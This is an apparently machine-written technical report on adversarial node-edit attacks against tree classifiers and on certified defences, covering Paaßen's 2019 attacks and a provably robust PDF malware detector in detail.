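# Defending classifiers of trees against adversarial edits

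## Trees as inputs, tree edits and kinds of defence

A tree classifier takes a tree as input and returns a label. A parser builds a tree from source code, a PDF file links its pages and scripts in a tree, and chemists draw branched sugar molecules as trees. People use tree classifiers to flag malicious documents, guess who wrote a piece of code or find programs with security holes, and in several of these tasks someone has a reason to fool the classifier. In *Adversarial Edit Attacks for Tree Data*, Paaßen (2019) attacked seven tree classifiers by deleting, inserting and relabelling nodes, and concluded by calling for defences.

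This report is about trees as inputs, not decision trees, which are models that reach an answer by applying a series of tests to the input.

### Three trees

In a labelled ordered tree, every node has a label and the children of each node have a fixed order. Such a tree can be written with nested brackets. For example, a(b, c) is a node a with children b and c.

Python's parser turns the line of code x = 1 into the abstract syntax tree Module(Assign(Name, Constant)). The Module node stands for the whole file and the Assign node for the assignment. The Assign node's children are a Name node for x and a Constant node for 1, in that order. (The parser also marks the Name node to record that the line writes to x, which makes no difference here.) The example comes from Python's documentation, a copy of which is at remotebranch.eu.

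*Hidost* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2016) uses a two-page PDF as an example. The file's root object, the Catalog, has an entry for the pages and an entry called OpenAction, which holds a script that displays a greeting. With some details omitted, the tree is Catalog(Pages(Count, Kids(Page, Page)), OpenAction(S, JS)), where JS is the script. The file is strictly a graph with cycles, because each Page object also points back to its parent. Detectors turn it into a tree by keeping only the shortest path to each object. The entries of a PDF dictionary also have no order, so whoever builds a labelled ordered tree from the file has to impose one.

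A glycan is a molecule built from sugar units, which can form branches. N-glycans, a large family that cells attach to proteins, share a core of five units. The core starts with two units of N-acetylglucosamine (GlcNAc) in a row, followed by a mannose (Man) that branches to two more mannoses. As a tree, the core is GlcNAc(GlcNAc(Man(Man, Man))). The two outer mannoses attach at different positions on the central one, so a convention about those positions can determine the order of the two children.

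The children of each node must be ordered because no efficient algorithm is known for finding the distance between two unordered trees. *Pattern Matching in Trees and Strings* (2007) notes that this problem is NP-complete, even for binary trees with only two different labels.

### Node edits and tree edit distance

There are three node edits. Deleting a node removes it, and its children move up to take its place under its parent. Inserting a node does the reverse, adding a new child to an existing node and optionally moving a consecutive run of that node's children under the new one. Relabelling changes a node's label without changing the tree's shape. The tree edit distance between two trees is the smallest number of node edits that turns one into the other.

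Paaßen (2018), in *Revisiting the tree edit distance and its backtracing*, works through a five-node example, from a(b(c, d), e) to f(g):

1. Relabel a as f, which gives f(b(c, d), e).
2. Delete b, which gives f(c, d, e). The nodes c and d have moved up a level.
3. Delete c, which gives f(d, e).
4. Relabel d as g, which gives f(g, e).
5. Delete e, which gives f(g).

That is five edits, the fewest possible. The two trees share no labels, so a script has to relabel or delete each of the five original nodes, and one edit can relabel or delete only one node.

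For larger trees the standard method is a dynamic program that Zhang and Shasha published in 1989. *RTED* (Pawlik and Augsten, 2012) sets out the underlying recursion in full. The recursion starts at the roots of the two trees and uses whichever of three options gives the smallest distance: deleting the first root and comparing what remains with the second tree; inserting the second root and comparing the first tree with what remains of the second; or pairing the two roots, adding 1 if their labels differ, and comparing what lies below them. Removing a root can leave several trees side by side. The pairing option then matches the last tree of one group with the last tree of the other and adds the distance between the remaining trees.

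In the example, if we delete a, we must then turn b(c, d) and e into f(g), which takes four more edits, for a total of five. If we insert f, we must turn the whole first tree into the single node g, which takes five more edits, for a total of six. If we relabel a as f, we must turn b(c, d) and e into g, which takes four more edits, for a total of five. The minimum is therefore five, which we can reach by either deleting a or relabelling it as f.

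The program solves each of these smaller problems once, starting from the smallest, and stores the answers it will need again. For trees of m and n nodes, it takes time proportional to m²n² in the worst case and memory proportional to mn. Two trees of a thousand nodes each could need on the order of 10¹² steps. The running time depends heavily on the shape of the trees. Pawlik and Augsten give a time of about n² log² n when the depth grows only with the logarithm of the size, which is nearer 10⁸ steps for a thousand nodes.

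A faster algorithm by Nogler, Polak and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Weighted and Unweighted Tree Edit Distance and APSP Equivalence*, cut the worst-case running time to about n^2.686 when every edit costs 1, against n² for comparing two strings. The exponent depends on how fast computers can multiply matrices. OpenAI's 2026 bound of 9/4 on the matrix multiplication exponent, mentioned in *Tree Edit Distance* (Hu, Kociumaka and colleagues, 2026), lowers it to 2.625. Algorithms for trees that are close together are more useful for judging an attack. Hu and colleagues cite one that runs in roughly n + k⁶ steps when at most k edits separate the trees, so checking that an attacker stayed within three or four edits is fast even for big trees.

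Some studies count subtree edits, each of which inserts or deletes a whole branch. Removing b(c, d) from the example takes one subtree edit or three node edits. A guarantee against one subtree edit may therefore cover far larger changes than a guarantee against one node edit, so the two numbers are not comparable.

### How a tree differs from an image

Most research on fooling classifiers concerns images. An attacker who knows the network can compute how its error changes as each pixel gets slightly brighter or darker, then adjust all the pixels in the harmful direction. Trees can't be adjusted by small amounts like this, because a node is either present or absent and its label is one of a set of distinct symbols. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes the difficulty for software. An attacker can work out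 which input numbers would fool the classifier, but usually has no direct way to turn those numbers back into a working program. This slows attackers down but doesn't stop them. Paaßen's 2019 attack used no gradients, only the classifier's answers to a modest number of queries.

A single edit can also affect many nodes. In the example, deleting b moved c and d up a level, and any branches below them would have moved up too. If a classifier represents each node by its path from the root, the deletion changes the representation of every node in those branches.

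Many edited trees are not valid objects. Deleting the Assign node from the tree for x = 1 gives Module(Name, Constant). Python will not compile this tree, because the grammar in the *ast* module's documentation allows only statements directly under a Module node, and a bare name or constant is an expression. PDF readers are less strict. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) points out that many of them can decode a stream of data without a correct length field, and that malware authors delete the field to evade detection.

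For a defender, invalid trees mainly make a guarantee harder to obtain. A guarantee that covers every possible node edit is still sound, but it also covers many trees that no attacker could submit.

### Small edits and label-preserving edits

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a classifier that was right becomes wrong. This definition assumes that the alteration leaves the true label unchanged, which is usually a safe assumption for a photograph with faint noise but often fails for trees. In a program that sorts a list, relabelling one comparison from "less than" to "greater than" can reverse the order of the output. If the label describes what the program does, a classifier that keeps its answer is then wrong.

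A program can also behave the same after many edits. For example, renaming a variable that occurs forty times takes forty relabellings, if names count as node labels. Edits that change a program but not its behaviour are called semantics-preserving edits. The set of all trees within k edits is therefore a poor stand-in for the set of trees that deserve the same class label, because it includes some trees that deserve a different label and misses many that deserve the same one.

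A defence needs stability under label-preserving edits. Researchers can more easily measure stability under small edits, but pushing it too far does harm. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed this on images of handwritten digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They took a model proven to classify 87% of test images correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then they made changes within that limit that turned one digit into another to the human eye. The proof still held, but the answer it guaranteed was now wrong. The model agreed with human labellers on 60% of the images altered automatically and on 12% of those altered by hand, which is about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits.

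The same paper proves that building a distance which always places inputs of the same class nearer than inputs of another class is as hard as solving the classification task. Changing the weights of the three node edits is therefore unlikely to give tree edit distance this property in general. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) reports related evidence for graphs, of which trees are a special case. It found that for most nodes, the usual sets of "small" changes include a large fraction that alter the meaning, and that every graph neural network it assessed kept its answer beyond the point where the meaning changed.

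How much this matters depends on the task. A malicious PDF stays malicious however many harmless pages someone adds, so large insertions can preserve its label. It is harder to tell whether an edit preserves a program's behaviour, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike. Researchers either restrict themselves to edits that preserve behaviour by construction, such as consistent renaming, or run both versions on a set of tests, which can miss differences the tests do not exercise.

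### Tested and certified robustness

The most common defence is adversarial training, which means training on altered inputs chosen to raise the classifier's loss (the measure of error that training reduces). For each training tree T with label y, the ideal procedure looks for the worst tree T′ in a permitted set S(T) and adjusts the network's weights θ to solve

min over θ of Σ max over T′ in S(T) of L(y, f_θ(T′)),

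where f_θ is the classifier, L the loss, and the sum runs over the training trees. Nobody can usually compute the inner maximum exactly. In practice an attack searches for a bad T′ and the training uses whatever turns up, so a weak attack leaves the classifier exposed to a stronger one.

Researchers test a defence by attacking it and reporting the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs whose classification the attack changes. The test means little unless the attack is adaptive. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of how it works. Even surviving an adaptive attack has proved to be weak evidence that a defence works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences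 they took from leading machine-learning conferences, though nearly all had survived adaptive attacks by their own designers. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes similar earlier results, in which researchers circumvented ten detection methods in one case and seven of nine defences from a single 2018 conference in another.

Adaptive attacks can now be automated, although the 2020 paper held that they could not. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model agents could break published defences on their own. One agent broke 13% of the real defences, and another, built on a stronger model, broke 21%. A defence that has survived only the attacks of its day is therefore likely to face more attackers, whose attacks will take less human effort.

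A certificate is a proof that no edit within a stated set changes the classifier's answer on a given input. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, frame certification as finding the smallest margin over the permitted set, where the margin is the classifier's score for the correct class minus its score for some other class. If this minimum is above zero for every other class, the input is certified. Trying every edited tree is rarely feasible, since a tree of 100 nodes with 50 possible labels has about 19 billion variants that differ in exactly three labels, before counting insertions or deletions. Methods therefore compute a lower bound on the smallest margin. This bound is often loose, so a failure to certify does not show that an adversarial example exists. Some methods give proofs that hold only with a stated high probability, such as 99.9%.

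Certified accuracy, which Chen and colleagues call verified robust accuracy, is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right with a certificate. When the permitted set is "up to r edits", the certified radius is the largest r that the proof covers.

Attacks put an upper bound on a classifier's accuracy against the worst permitted edits, and certificates put a lower bound on it. Suppose a classifier is right on 90 of 100 test trees, an attack flips 30 of those, and certificates cover 45. Its accuracy against the worst permitted edits is then between 45% and 60%. A better attack could lower the upper bound, but no attack limited to permitted edits could push accuracy below 45%. The gap between the bounds can be wide. For some language models under synonym substitution, *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) can place the true figure only between 0% and about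 50%, because its method certified nothing and about half the answers stayed correct under attack.

Certificates still invite overconfidence. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that a certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. A classifier that gives every tree the same label is certified on every input, and an input that an attacker has already altered can be certified too. Certified accuracy addresses the first of these problems on a test set, where the true labels are known, but a deployed classifier has no such labels. A certificate also covers only the stated edits, so a guarantee against deleted branches does not cover relabelled nodes.

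### Families of defence

Adversarial training retrains the classifier on edited trees. Interval analysis passes a whole range of inputs through the network at once to bound its possible outputs. Defenders can also restrict the classifier to part of the input, so that edits to the rest have no effect. Normalisation rewrites each tree to a standard form before classification, which undoes some of the attacker's edits. Randomised smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of the tree and returns the majority answer. A distance-based classifier labels a tree by how many edits separate it from known examples, so an attacker who makes k edits can change each distance by at most k.

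## The 2019 edit attacks on seven tree classifiers

Paaßen presented the attacks at a data engineering conference in Manchester in November 2019. They are black-box attacks, because they use only the classifier's answers. Paaßen wrote that nobody had yet developed an adversarial attack for tree data, which was a little too strong. Earlier attackers had mutated the object trees of PDF files. *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code* (2019), which appeared about three months before Paaßen's preprint, describes a black-box attack that rewrites programs to disguise who wrote them. Paaßen's attacks are more general because they need only the three node edits, so they work on any labelled ordered tree, including those that represent programs or molecules.

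Ideally, an attacker who starts from a tree x and wants the label ℓ would find the tree z that is closest to x among all trees the classifier f labels ℓ:

minimise d(z, x)² subject to f(z) = ℓ,

where d is the tree edit distance. There are far too many trees to search, so both of Paaßen's attacks look at only a few of them.

### Random edits and edits towards a neighbour

The simpler attack makes random node edits until the classifier's prediction changes. It doubles the number of edits in each round, then does a binary search for a shorter initial run of those edits that still changes the prediction. Paaßen stopped attacking a tree after 100 edits.

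A long run of random edits can leave little of the original tree, and a changed answer then proves nothing. Paaßen therefore added a rule that the altered tree counts as a success only if it is closer to the original than to any correctly classified tree with a different label. For example, an altered tree that changes the classifier's answer counts if it is four edits from the original and six from the nearest such tree, but not if it is six edits from the original and four from the nearest such tree.

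The other attack, which Paaßen calls backtracing, edits x toward a real example. The attacker picks the nearest tree y that the classifier labels ℓ and computes a shortest edit script from x to y. The complete script turns x into y, so the classifier's answer must become ℓ at some point along the way, which random edits cannot guarantee. A binary search then looks for that point. The script never has more edits than the total number of nodes in the two trees, because the attacker could delete all of x and insert all of y. For two trees of 500 nodes each, that is at most 1,000 edits, which the search can cover in ten queries. The attacker needs a collection of similar trees from which to choose y.

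If the classifier's answer changes in the first half of the script, the altered tree automatically satisfies the closeness rule. Suppose the script turns x into y in n edits and the attacker applies the first k. Because no shorter script exists, the altered tree z is exactly k edits from x and n − k from y, so it is closer to x whenever k is less than n/2. Paaßen's proof compares z only with y, but the triangle inequality extends it to other trees. If y is the nearest tree whose label differs from x's, every tree with a different label from x is at least n edits from x and so at least n − k from z. With more than two classes, this extension works only if the attacker aims for the nearest tree with any other label.

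### The binary search on an eight-edit script

Take a script of eight edits, and suppose the classifier keeps its original answer after one or two edits and gives the target label from the third edit onwards. The search starts with the range 1 to 8 and repeatedly tests the middle, rounding down:

1. It applies the first four edits. The answer is the target label, so the range shrinks to 1 to 4.
2. It applies the first two edits. The answer is still the original label, so the range becomes 3 to 4.
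3. It applies the first three edits. The answer is the target label, so only 3 remains.

The attack returns the tree reached after three edits. This tree is three edits from x and five from y, so it passes the closeness rule if y is the nearest tree with another label. The attack used three queries, while testing every intermediate tree would have taken seven.

The search assumes that once the label changes, it stays changed, but a classifier doesn't have to behave that way. Suppose the classifier gives the target label after two and three edits, the original label after four and five, and the target label again from six onwards. The search tests four edits and gets the original label, tests six and gets the target, then tests five and gets the original. It returns the tree after six edits, which does have the target label, although two edits would have been enough.

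The search always ends at a change to the target label, because the tree just before its range never has that label and the tree at the end of its range always does. But it can miss an earlier change, which can turn a success into a failure. In the example, the tree after six edits is six edits from x and only two from y, so it breaks the closeness rule, while the tree after two edits would have passed. The attack's success rates are therefore lower than they could have been with the same scripts. Checking every intermediate tree would have fixed this, but it would have taken four more queries in the example and about 90 more for a script of 100 edits.

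The attack also considers only the trees along a single ordering of the eight edits, although an attacker could apply any subset of them, up to 256 combinations in all. Paaßen recognised that this search space may be too constrained, since random edits generally found altered trees closer to the original.

### Five kernel machines and two networks

Five of the seven classifiers are support vector machines, which score a new tree by adding up its similarities to the training trees, each multiplied by a learned weight that is positive for one class and negative for the other. The five differ only in their kernel, the function that measures similarity.

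Two of the kernels start from the tree edit distance. The linear kernel turns distances into similarities by subtracting averages. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel is

k(x, y) = exp(−d(x, y)² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical trees and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Paaßen chose σ from half, one and two times the average distance in the data set. At a distance of σ the similarity is about 0.61. One edit changes any distance by at most one, so the scores of these two machines tend to move gradually.

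The other three are tree kernels, which count the fragments that two trees share and give larger fragments less weight. The subtree kernel counts only complete branches, which consist of a node and everything below it. The subset tree kernel also counts branches that stop early, as long as each node keeps either all its children or none. The partial tree kernel also counts fragments in which a node keeps only some of its children. A single edit can change many complete branches. The tree a(b(c, d), e) has five: the whole tree, b(c, d), c, d and e. If an attacker relabels c as x, only d and e stay the same, because the other three contain c.

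The remaining two classifiers are neural networks that work from the leaves upwards. A recursive network encodes each branch as a list of numbers, using the codes of the branches below it:

G(x(T₁, …, Tₘ)) = sigm(Wˣ · (G(T₁) + … + G(Tₘ)) + bˣ).

Here x is the label of the top node, T₁ to Tₘ are the branches under it, and sigm maps each number into the range from 0 to 1. Each label has its own matrix Wˣ and vector bˣ. A final linear layer turns the code of the whole tree into a score for each class. The network adds up the codes of the children, so their order does not affect the result. Paaßen used ten numbers per code and trained the network until the training loss fell below 0.01.

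A tree echo state network has the same structure, but its matrices and vectors keep their initial random values. Training fits only the final layer, by linear regression, so it is very quick.

Paaßen attacked these classifiers on four data sets. MiniPalindrome has 48 Java programs in six classes, and Sorting has 64 in two. Cystic has 160 glycans and Leukemia has 442, both in two classes. Sorting and both glycan sets have more examples of one class than of the other. Paaßen divided MiniPalindrome into 6 parts, Sorting into 8 and each glycan set into 10, then tested on each part in turn after training on the rest. Each part held eight programs, about 16 Cystic glycans or about 44 Leukemia glycans. The experiments ran on an ordinary laptop.

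### How often the attacks succeeded

Before any attack, the classifiers correctly classified 85–100% of trees in MiniPalindrome, 70–94% in Sorting, 71–76% in Cystic and 88–95% in Leukemia. The table shows the percentage of test trees on which each attack succeeded under the closeness rule. Results for random edits are before the slash, and those for script-following edits are after it.

| Classifier | MiniPalindrome | Sorting | Cystic | Leukemia |
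|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear kernel | 9 / 52 | 2 / 44 | 0 / 14 | 0 / 27 |
| RBF kernel | 6 / 52 | 18 / 42 | 0 / 22 | 0 / 20 |
| Subtree kernel | 86 / 72 | 65 / 61 | 0 / 49 | 0 / 21 |
| Subset tree kernel | 78 / 54 | 42 / 49 | 0 / 34 | 0 / 19 |
| Partial tree kernel | 80 / 54 | 42 / 50 | 0 / 35 | 0 / 20 |
| Recursive network | 72 / 79 | 64 / 26 | 46 / 33 | 41 / 24 |
| Tree echo state network | 95 / 71 | 84 / 20 | 63 / 36 | 69 / 36 |

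Random edits did the most damage to the echo state network, with success rates of 95% on MiniPalindrome and 69% on Leukemia. They never succeeded against the kernel machines on either glycan data set. Edits that followed a script worked against every classifier on every data set, with success rates of 14–49% on Cystic.

Paaßen pooled the test parts from all four data sets and compared the two attacks statistically. The attack that followed a script was clearly more successful than random edits against the linear and RBF kernels, and slightly more successful against the subtree and subset tree kernels. The test showed no difference for the partial tree kernel. Random edits did better against both networks.

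Successful random attacks on the echo state network often needed only a few edits. On MiniPalindrome, the altered tree's distance from the original was on average 0.08 times its distance from the nearest tree with the new label. The network's design may explain why. Parsers normally give every Java file the same kind of root node, so the final layer was trained only on codes produced by that root's matrix. Relabelling the root replaces that matrix with another random one, which gives the final layer a code unlike any in its training. This one edit could be enough to change the answer. Paaßen did not report which edits changed the answers, so this explanation is untested. If it is right, many of the successful attacks produced trees that no parser would produce.

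Elsewhere, the averages of this distance ratio make random edits look better than they are. A random attack that reaches 100 edits without success has no ratio and is left out of the average, whereas a script always reaches the target label and so always has a ratio. Most of the averages for the script-following attack are above 1, up to 3.2 for the linear kernel on Leukemia. A successful attack must have a ratio below 1, so these averages must include many attempts that failed the closeness rule. Random edits nearly always succeeded against the echo state network on MiniPalindrome, so this bias can only be small there, and the gap between 0.08 for random edits and 1.57 for the script-following attack is probably real.

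The success rates also do not give the accuracy under attack. On Sorting, the echo state network classified 70% of trees correctly, yet random edits succeeded on 84%. The rate either excludes trees that the network had already misclassified or counts some of them as successes.

### Are kernel machines safer?

The zeros in the table are weak evidence that kernel machines can defend glycan classifiers, because the other attack succeeded against the same machines on 14–49% of Cystic trees and 19–27% of Leukemia trees. On Sorting, that attack reversed the ranking, with success rates of 42–61% against the kernel machines and 20–26% against the networks.

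An attacker can try both methods, so the higher of the two rates is a better measure of each classifier's weakness. By that measure, the echo state network is the weakest on all four data sets, at 63–95%. The recursive network is at 41–79%, and the three tree kernels overlap with it on every set except Leukemia. The subtree kernel is slightly worse than the recursive network on three of the four sets. Only the linear and RBF kernels, at 14–52%, do better than both networks on every set.

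Part of these two kernels' advantage probably comes from the scoring. They classify trees by tree edit distance, and the closeness rule uses the same distance to determine whether an altered tree still belongs with the original. A classifier that relies on another feature of the trees will differ from the rule more often, even where that feature is a better guide to the true label.

The samples are also small. With eight programs in a test part, one program shifts that part's rate by 12.5 percentage points if all eight count toward it. The RBF kernel's 6% on MiniPalindrome amounts to about three programs out of 48. On Cystic, the subtree kernel's 49% has a standard deviation of 23 points across the ten parts. Results from different test parts are not independent either, because the classifiers shared most of their training data, so the statistical comparisons are less reliable than they look.

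More important for a defender, neither attack adapted to the classifier. Anyone who knows a kernel machine's weights can calculate its exact score for any edited tree, then repeatedly make the single edit that moves the score furthest in the wrong direction. For a tree of 50 nodes and 20 possible labels, a computer can easily compare the 50 deletions, 950 relabellings and all the insertions at each step. An attacker could also use gradients to choose edits against the recursive network. The zeros show that up to 100 random edits failed, which is little evidence that carefully chosen edits would fail too.

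Whether the successful attacks exposed real errors is just as uncertain. Paaßen did not check that edited programs still ran, that edited glycans were possible molecules, or that either kept its true label. This is especially a problem for the script-following attack, which turns a tree step by step into a member of another class. A tree altered just short of halfway passes the closeness rule but may already belong to the new class. The classifier may therefore have been right in some of the attacks counted as successes, so the success rates could overstate the classifiers' weakness as well as understate it.

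The authorship attack of May 2019 avoided this problem by using only semantics-preserving edits, and Paaßen also suggests looking for search spaces based on meaning. The adjustable edit costs in Paaßen's tutorial on tree edit distance would not be enough for programs. They depend only on a node's label, not its position, so a deletion that leaves a program working can have the same cost as one that breaks it.

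### The call for defences

Paaßen concludes that the results highlight the "need for defense mechanisms against adversarial attacks for tree classifiers", especially for neural networks. The results for the echo state network support the emphasis on neural networks better than those for the recursive network, whose rates are often similar to those of the tree kernels.

Searches by title, author and topic found no later paper that cites the attacks, and so none that directly answers the call, though a full citation index might list some. Paaßen's own work moved to a different problem. *Tree Echo State Autoencoders with Grammars* (Paaßen, Koprinska and Yacef, 2020) used the same kind of untrained network to turn trees into vectors and back, with the aim of training quickly and reconstructing trees accurately from little data.

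Defences for particular kinds of tree appeared independently of Paaßen's work. A month before the Manchester conference, Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, used gradients to find small changes that fool a model without altering what a program does, and compared several defences against them. *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (2020) trained models on edited programs, including some with added code that never runs. Both papers concern edits that preserve a program's behaviour, a much narrower set than Paaßen's.

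Proofs of robustness have mostly covered other kinds of data or other edits. *CERT-ED* (2024) gives guarantees for text when an attacker deletes, inserts or substitutes a limited number of words or pieces of words. The earlier *RS-Del* (2023) also covers sequences, and its review of related work mentions guarantees for sets of points, graphs, and PDF files in which an attacker inserts or deletes whole branches. A tree is a graph, but a guarantee based on the number of changed links is weaker for node edits, because one node edit can change several links. For example, deleting b from a(b(c, d), e) is one node edit, but in the graph it removes b and its three links, then adds two links to join c and d to a.

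## PDF malware detection with guarantees against subtree edits

Chen, Wang, She and Jana posted their defence for PDF files in April 2019, a few months before Paaßen's attacks appeared. They trained a neural network to detect malicious PDFs and proved, for most of their malicious test files, that certain insertions and deletions in the file's tree could not make the network classify the file as harmless.

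### The paths in a file

The network takes as input a list of 3,514 zeros and ones, rather than the tree itself. Each entry stands for one path from the root that occurred in the training files, and is 1 if the PDF being classified contains that path. This representation comes from Hidost, the detector by Šrndić and Laskov.

The two-page example file, Catalog(Pages(Count, Kids(Page, Page)), OpenAction(S, JS)), includes the paths /Pages/Count, /OpenAction/S and /OpenAction/JS. Both pages are under /Pages/Kids, so if each has a MediaBox entry giving its size, the two entries share the path /Pages/Kids/MediaBox and therefore one feature. Copying a page a hundred times does not change the network's input. Neither does rewriting the script, because the features record where a script is, not what it does. Such edits do not help an attacker evade detection, but the network also cannot use the script's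 contents to detect malware.

These features suit a proof because edits have a limited effect on them. An attacker who adds content under /Pages can switch at most 1,195 features from 0 to 1. PDFrate, another well-known detector, instead uses counts, such as the number of pages or characters in the author field. An attacker can insert pages until the page count reaches the largest integer the software allows, so there is no useful bound on the input.

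### Subtree distance and the five properties

The subtree distance between two PDFs is the number of branches directly below the root in which they differ:

d(x, x′) = |(B(x) ∪ B(x′)) − (B(x) ∩ B(x′))|,

where B(x) is the set of branches directly below the root of x. Deleting the whole OpenAction branch gives a distance of 1. Read literally, the formula counts an altered branch twice, because neither its old version nor its new one has a match in the other file. Chen and colleagues count it once, so adding a thousand pages under /Pages also gives a distance of 1. The 3,514 features cover 42 such branches.

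Chen and colleagues defined five properties. Each requires that a malicious file stay classified as malicious after any edit of one kind:

- Property A: deleting all or part of one branch.
- Property B: inserting anything in one branch.
- Property C: deleting all or part of two branches.
- Property D: inserting anything in 41 of the 42 branches.
- Property E: inserting anything in all 42 branches.

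Many of the permitted edits would be useless to an attacker. For example, a deletion may remove the malicious script, and an inserted script does not run without its S entry. Requiring the network to flag the resulting broken files is not a problem as long as harmless files do not look like them.

### One subtree edit and a thousand node edits

Every path ends at a different node, so if a file had none of the 1,195 paths under /Pages, an attacker would have to insert at least 1,195 nodes to add them all. The subtree distance would still be only 1. Property B allows up to 2^1,195 inputs (about 10^360) for this branch, one for each combination of those paths. The Metadata branch accounts for at most four features.

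A limit on node edits would therefore suit this task poorly. A guarantee against up to ten node edits would not cover an attacker who copies a few pages from a harmless document, which takes almost no effort. Raising the limit to 1,195 would cover that attacker, but it would also allow an attacker to replace every path in a small malicious file with those of a small harmless one. The two files would then have identical features, so no classifier could label both correctly. Subtree distance better reflects the attacker's effort, because copying a large branch takes about as much work as copying a small one.

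The five properties still do not cover some single-node edits. If an attacker relabels one node under /Pages, one path disappears and another appears. Property A permits only deletions and property B only insertions, so neither covers this edit unless the new path is missing from the 3,514 features. Deleting a node whose children move up can have the same effect.

Chen and colleagues left out replacements, reasoning that many are combinations of insertions and deletions. However, separate certificates for insertions and deletions do not cover the two combined. A file may be classified correctly after any single deletion or any single insertion and still be misclassified after one of each.

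### Interval analysis on a tiny network

Chen and colleagues proved these properties with interval analysis. A network with two inputs is enough to show how it works.

Let j be 1 because the file contains a script. Let p stand for a path under /Pages that the file lacks but an attacker could add, so p can range from 0 to 1. The network has two hidden units and a score:

h₁ = max(0, j + p)

h₂ = max(0, 2p − 1)

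s = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5

The network calls the file malicious if s is above zero. Simple interval analysis passes the range of p through the network one step at a time:

1. j + p lies between 1 and 2, so h₁ does too.
2. 2p − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1.
3. The lowest possible score is therefore 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5, and the highest is 2 − 0 − 0.5 = 1.5.

The lower bound is negative, so this analysis cannot certify the file. But the bound combines the smallest h₁, which requires p = 0, with the largest h₂, which requires p = 1, and p cannot be 0 and 1 at the same time.

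Symbolic interval analysis, which Chen and colleagues used, avoids some of this slack by tracking how each unit depends on the inputs. Here h₁ is exactly 1 + p. The unit h₂ bends at p = 0.5, so the method encloses it between straight lines. The upper line joins its values at p = 0 and p = 1, which gives h₂ ≤ p. The score is then at least (1 + p) − p − 0.5 = 0.5 for every p, so the method certifies the file.

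The features are always 0 or 1, but the analysis also covers the fractions in between. The proof remains sound, though the bound can be looser than necessary.

The real network has 3,514 inputs and two hidden layers of 200 units each. To check property B for one file, the analysis takes each of the 42 branches in turn, lets the missing features in that branch range from 0 to 1 and holds the other features fixed. The 3,416 malicious test files therefore require 143,472 checks. The same approach extends to tree-LSTMs, which are networks that read parsed sentences.

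### Training on the worst case

An ordinary network is unlikely to pass such checks, so Chen and colleagues also used the bounds in training. For each malicious file x with label y, the loss is

L(y, f_θ(x)) + max over x̃ in D(x) of L(y, f_θ(x̃)),

where f_θ is the network and D(x) is the set of inputs that the property permits. The first term is the ordinary loss on the original file, and the second is the worst-case loss that adversarial training also tries to reduce. They have equal weight, because earlier research had found that training only on the worst case lowers accuracy on ordinary files.

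Chen and colleagues used interval analysis to compute an upper bound on the second term, rather than estimating it with an attack. The true worst loss cannot exceed this bound, so lowering the bound also limits the loss. To train for several properties, they mixed small batches of files for each one. Training for properties A and B together took 84 minutes on a desktop computer, compared with less than a minute for the undefended network.

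### Certified accuracy and false alarms

The files came from Contagio, a public collection of malicious and harmless PDFs. For each model, the table shows how many false alarms per million harmless files its false positive rate implies, and the percentage of malicious test files with a certificate for each property. The "single-edit" model was trained on properties A and B, and the "unlimited-insertion" model on A, B and E.

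| Model | False alarms per million | One deletion (A) | One insertion (B) | Two deletions (C) | 41 insertions (D) | 42 insertions (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 700 | 90.25 | 0 | 49.82 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial training on A and B | 1,500 | 98.51 | 0 | 87.47 | 0 | 0 |
| Ensemble for A and B | 2,600 | 97.22 | 99.97 | 7.43 | 0 | 0 |
| Monotonic, 100 trees | 17,800 | 7.67 | 99.04 | 0 | 99.04 | 99.04 |
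| Single-edit | 5,600 | 99.68 | 91.86 | 85.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlimited-insertion | 18,900 | 99.03 | 99.00 | 58.58 | 88.96 | 88.99 |

The single-edit model has certificates for 99.68% of malicious files against one deletion, 91.86% against one insertion and 85.28% against two deletions. (The paper's conclusion gives 99.68% and 85.28% as its insertion and deletion results, but both are for deletions.) The model has no certificates against 41 or more insertions. A gradient attack limited to those insertions fooled it on every file, so the lack of certificates reflects a real weakness and not just a loose bound.

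Under the same kind of attack with one insertion, the single-edit model classified 99.97% of files correctly. Its true accuracy against the worst single insertion is therefore between 91.86% and 99.97%.

The guarantees come with more false alarms. The single-edit model has a false positive rate of 0.56%, against 0.07% for the undefended network, so it would flag about 5,600 of every million harmless files instead of 700. If one file in a thousand were malicious and both models caught every malicious file, about 85% of the single-edit model's alarms would be false, compared with about 41% of the undefended network's.

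The increase in false alarms is clear, but its exact size is uncertain because these rates come from few errors. The undefended network flagged two of the 2,698 harmless files in the test set, and the single-edit model flagged 15. For the single-edit model, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 3,000 to 9,000 false alarms per million.

Training a network on the insertion properties can cause false positives. If a malicious file has a certificate for property E, the network must flag every file that contains all of the malicious file's paths, and some harmless files will contain all the paths of a simple malicious one. Property B has the same effect only when all the extra paths are in one branch, which is less common. A model trained on E alone had a false positive rate of 1.93%, against 0.59% for one trained on B alone.

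Some certified figures in the paper are lower than they need to be. The model trained on E alone is certified on 99.21% of files against insertions in all 42 branches, but on only 91.86% against insertions in one. A certificate for all 42 branches also covers insertions in any one of them, so the second figure should be at least 99.21%. Chen and colleagues ran the interval analysis separately for each property and did not carry results over between them.

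### Adversarial training, ensembles and monotonic classifiers

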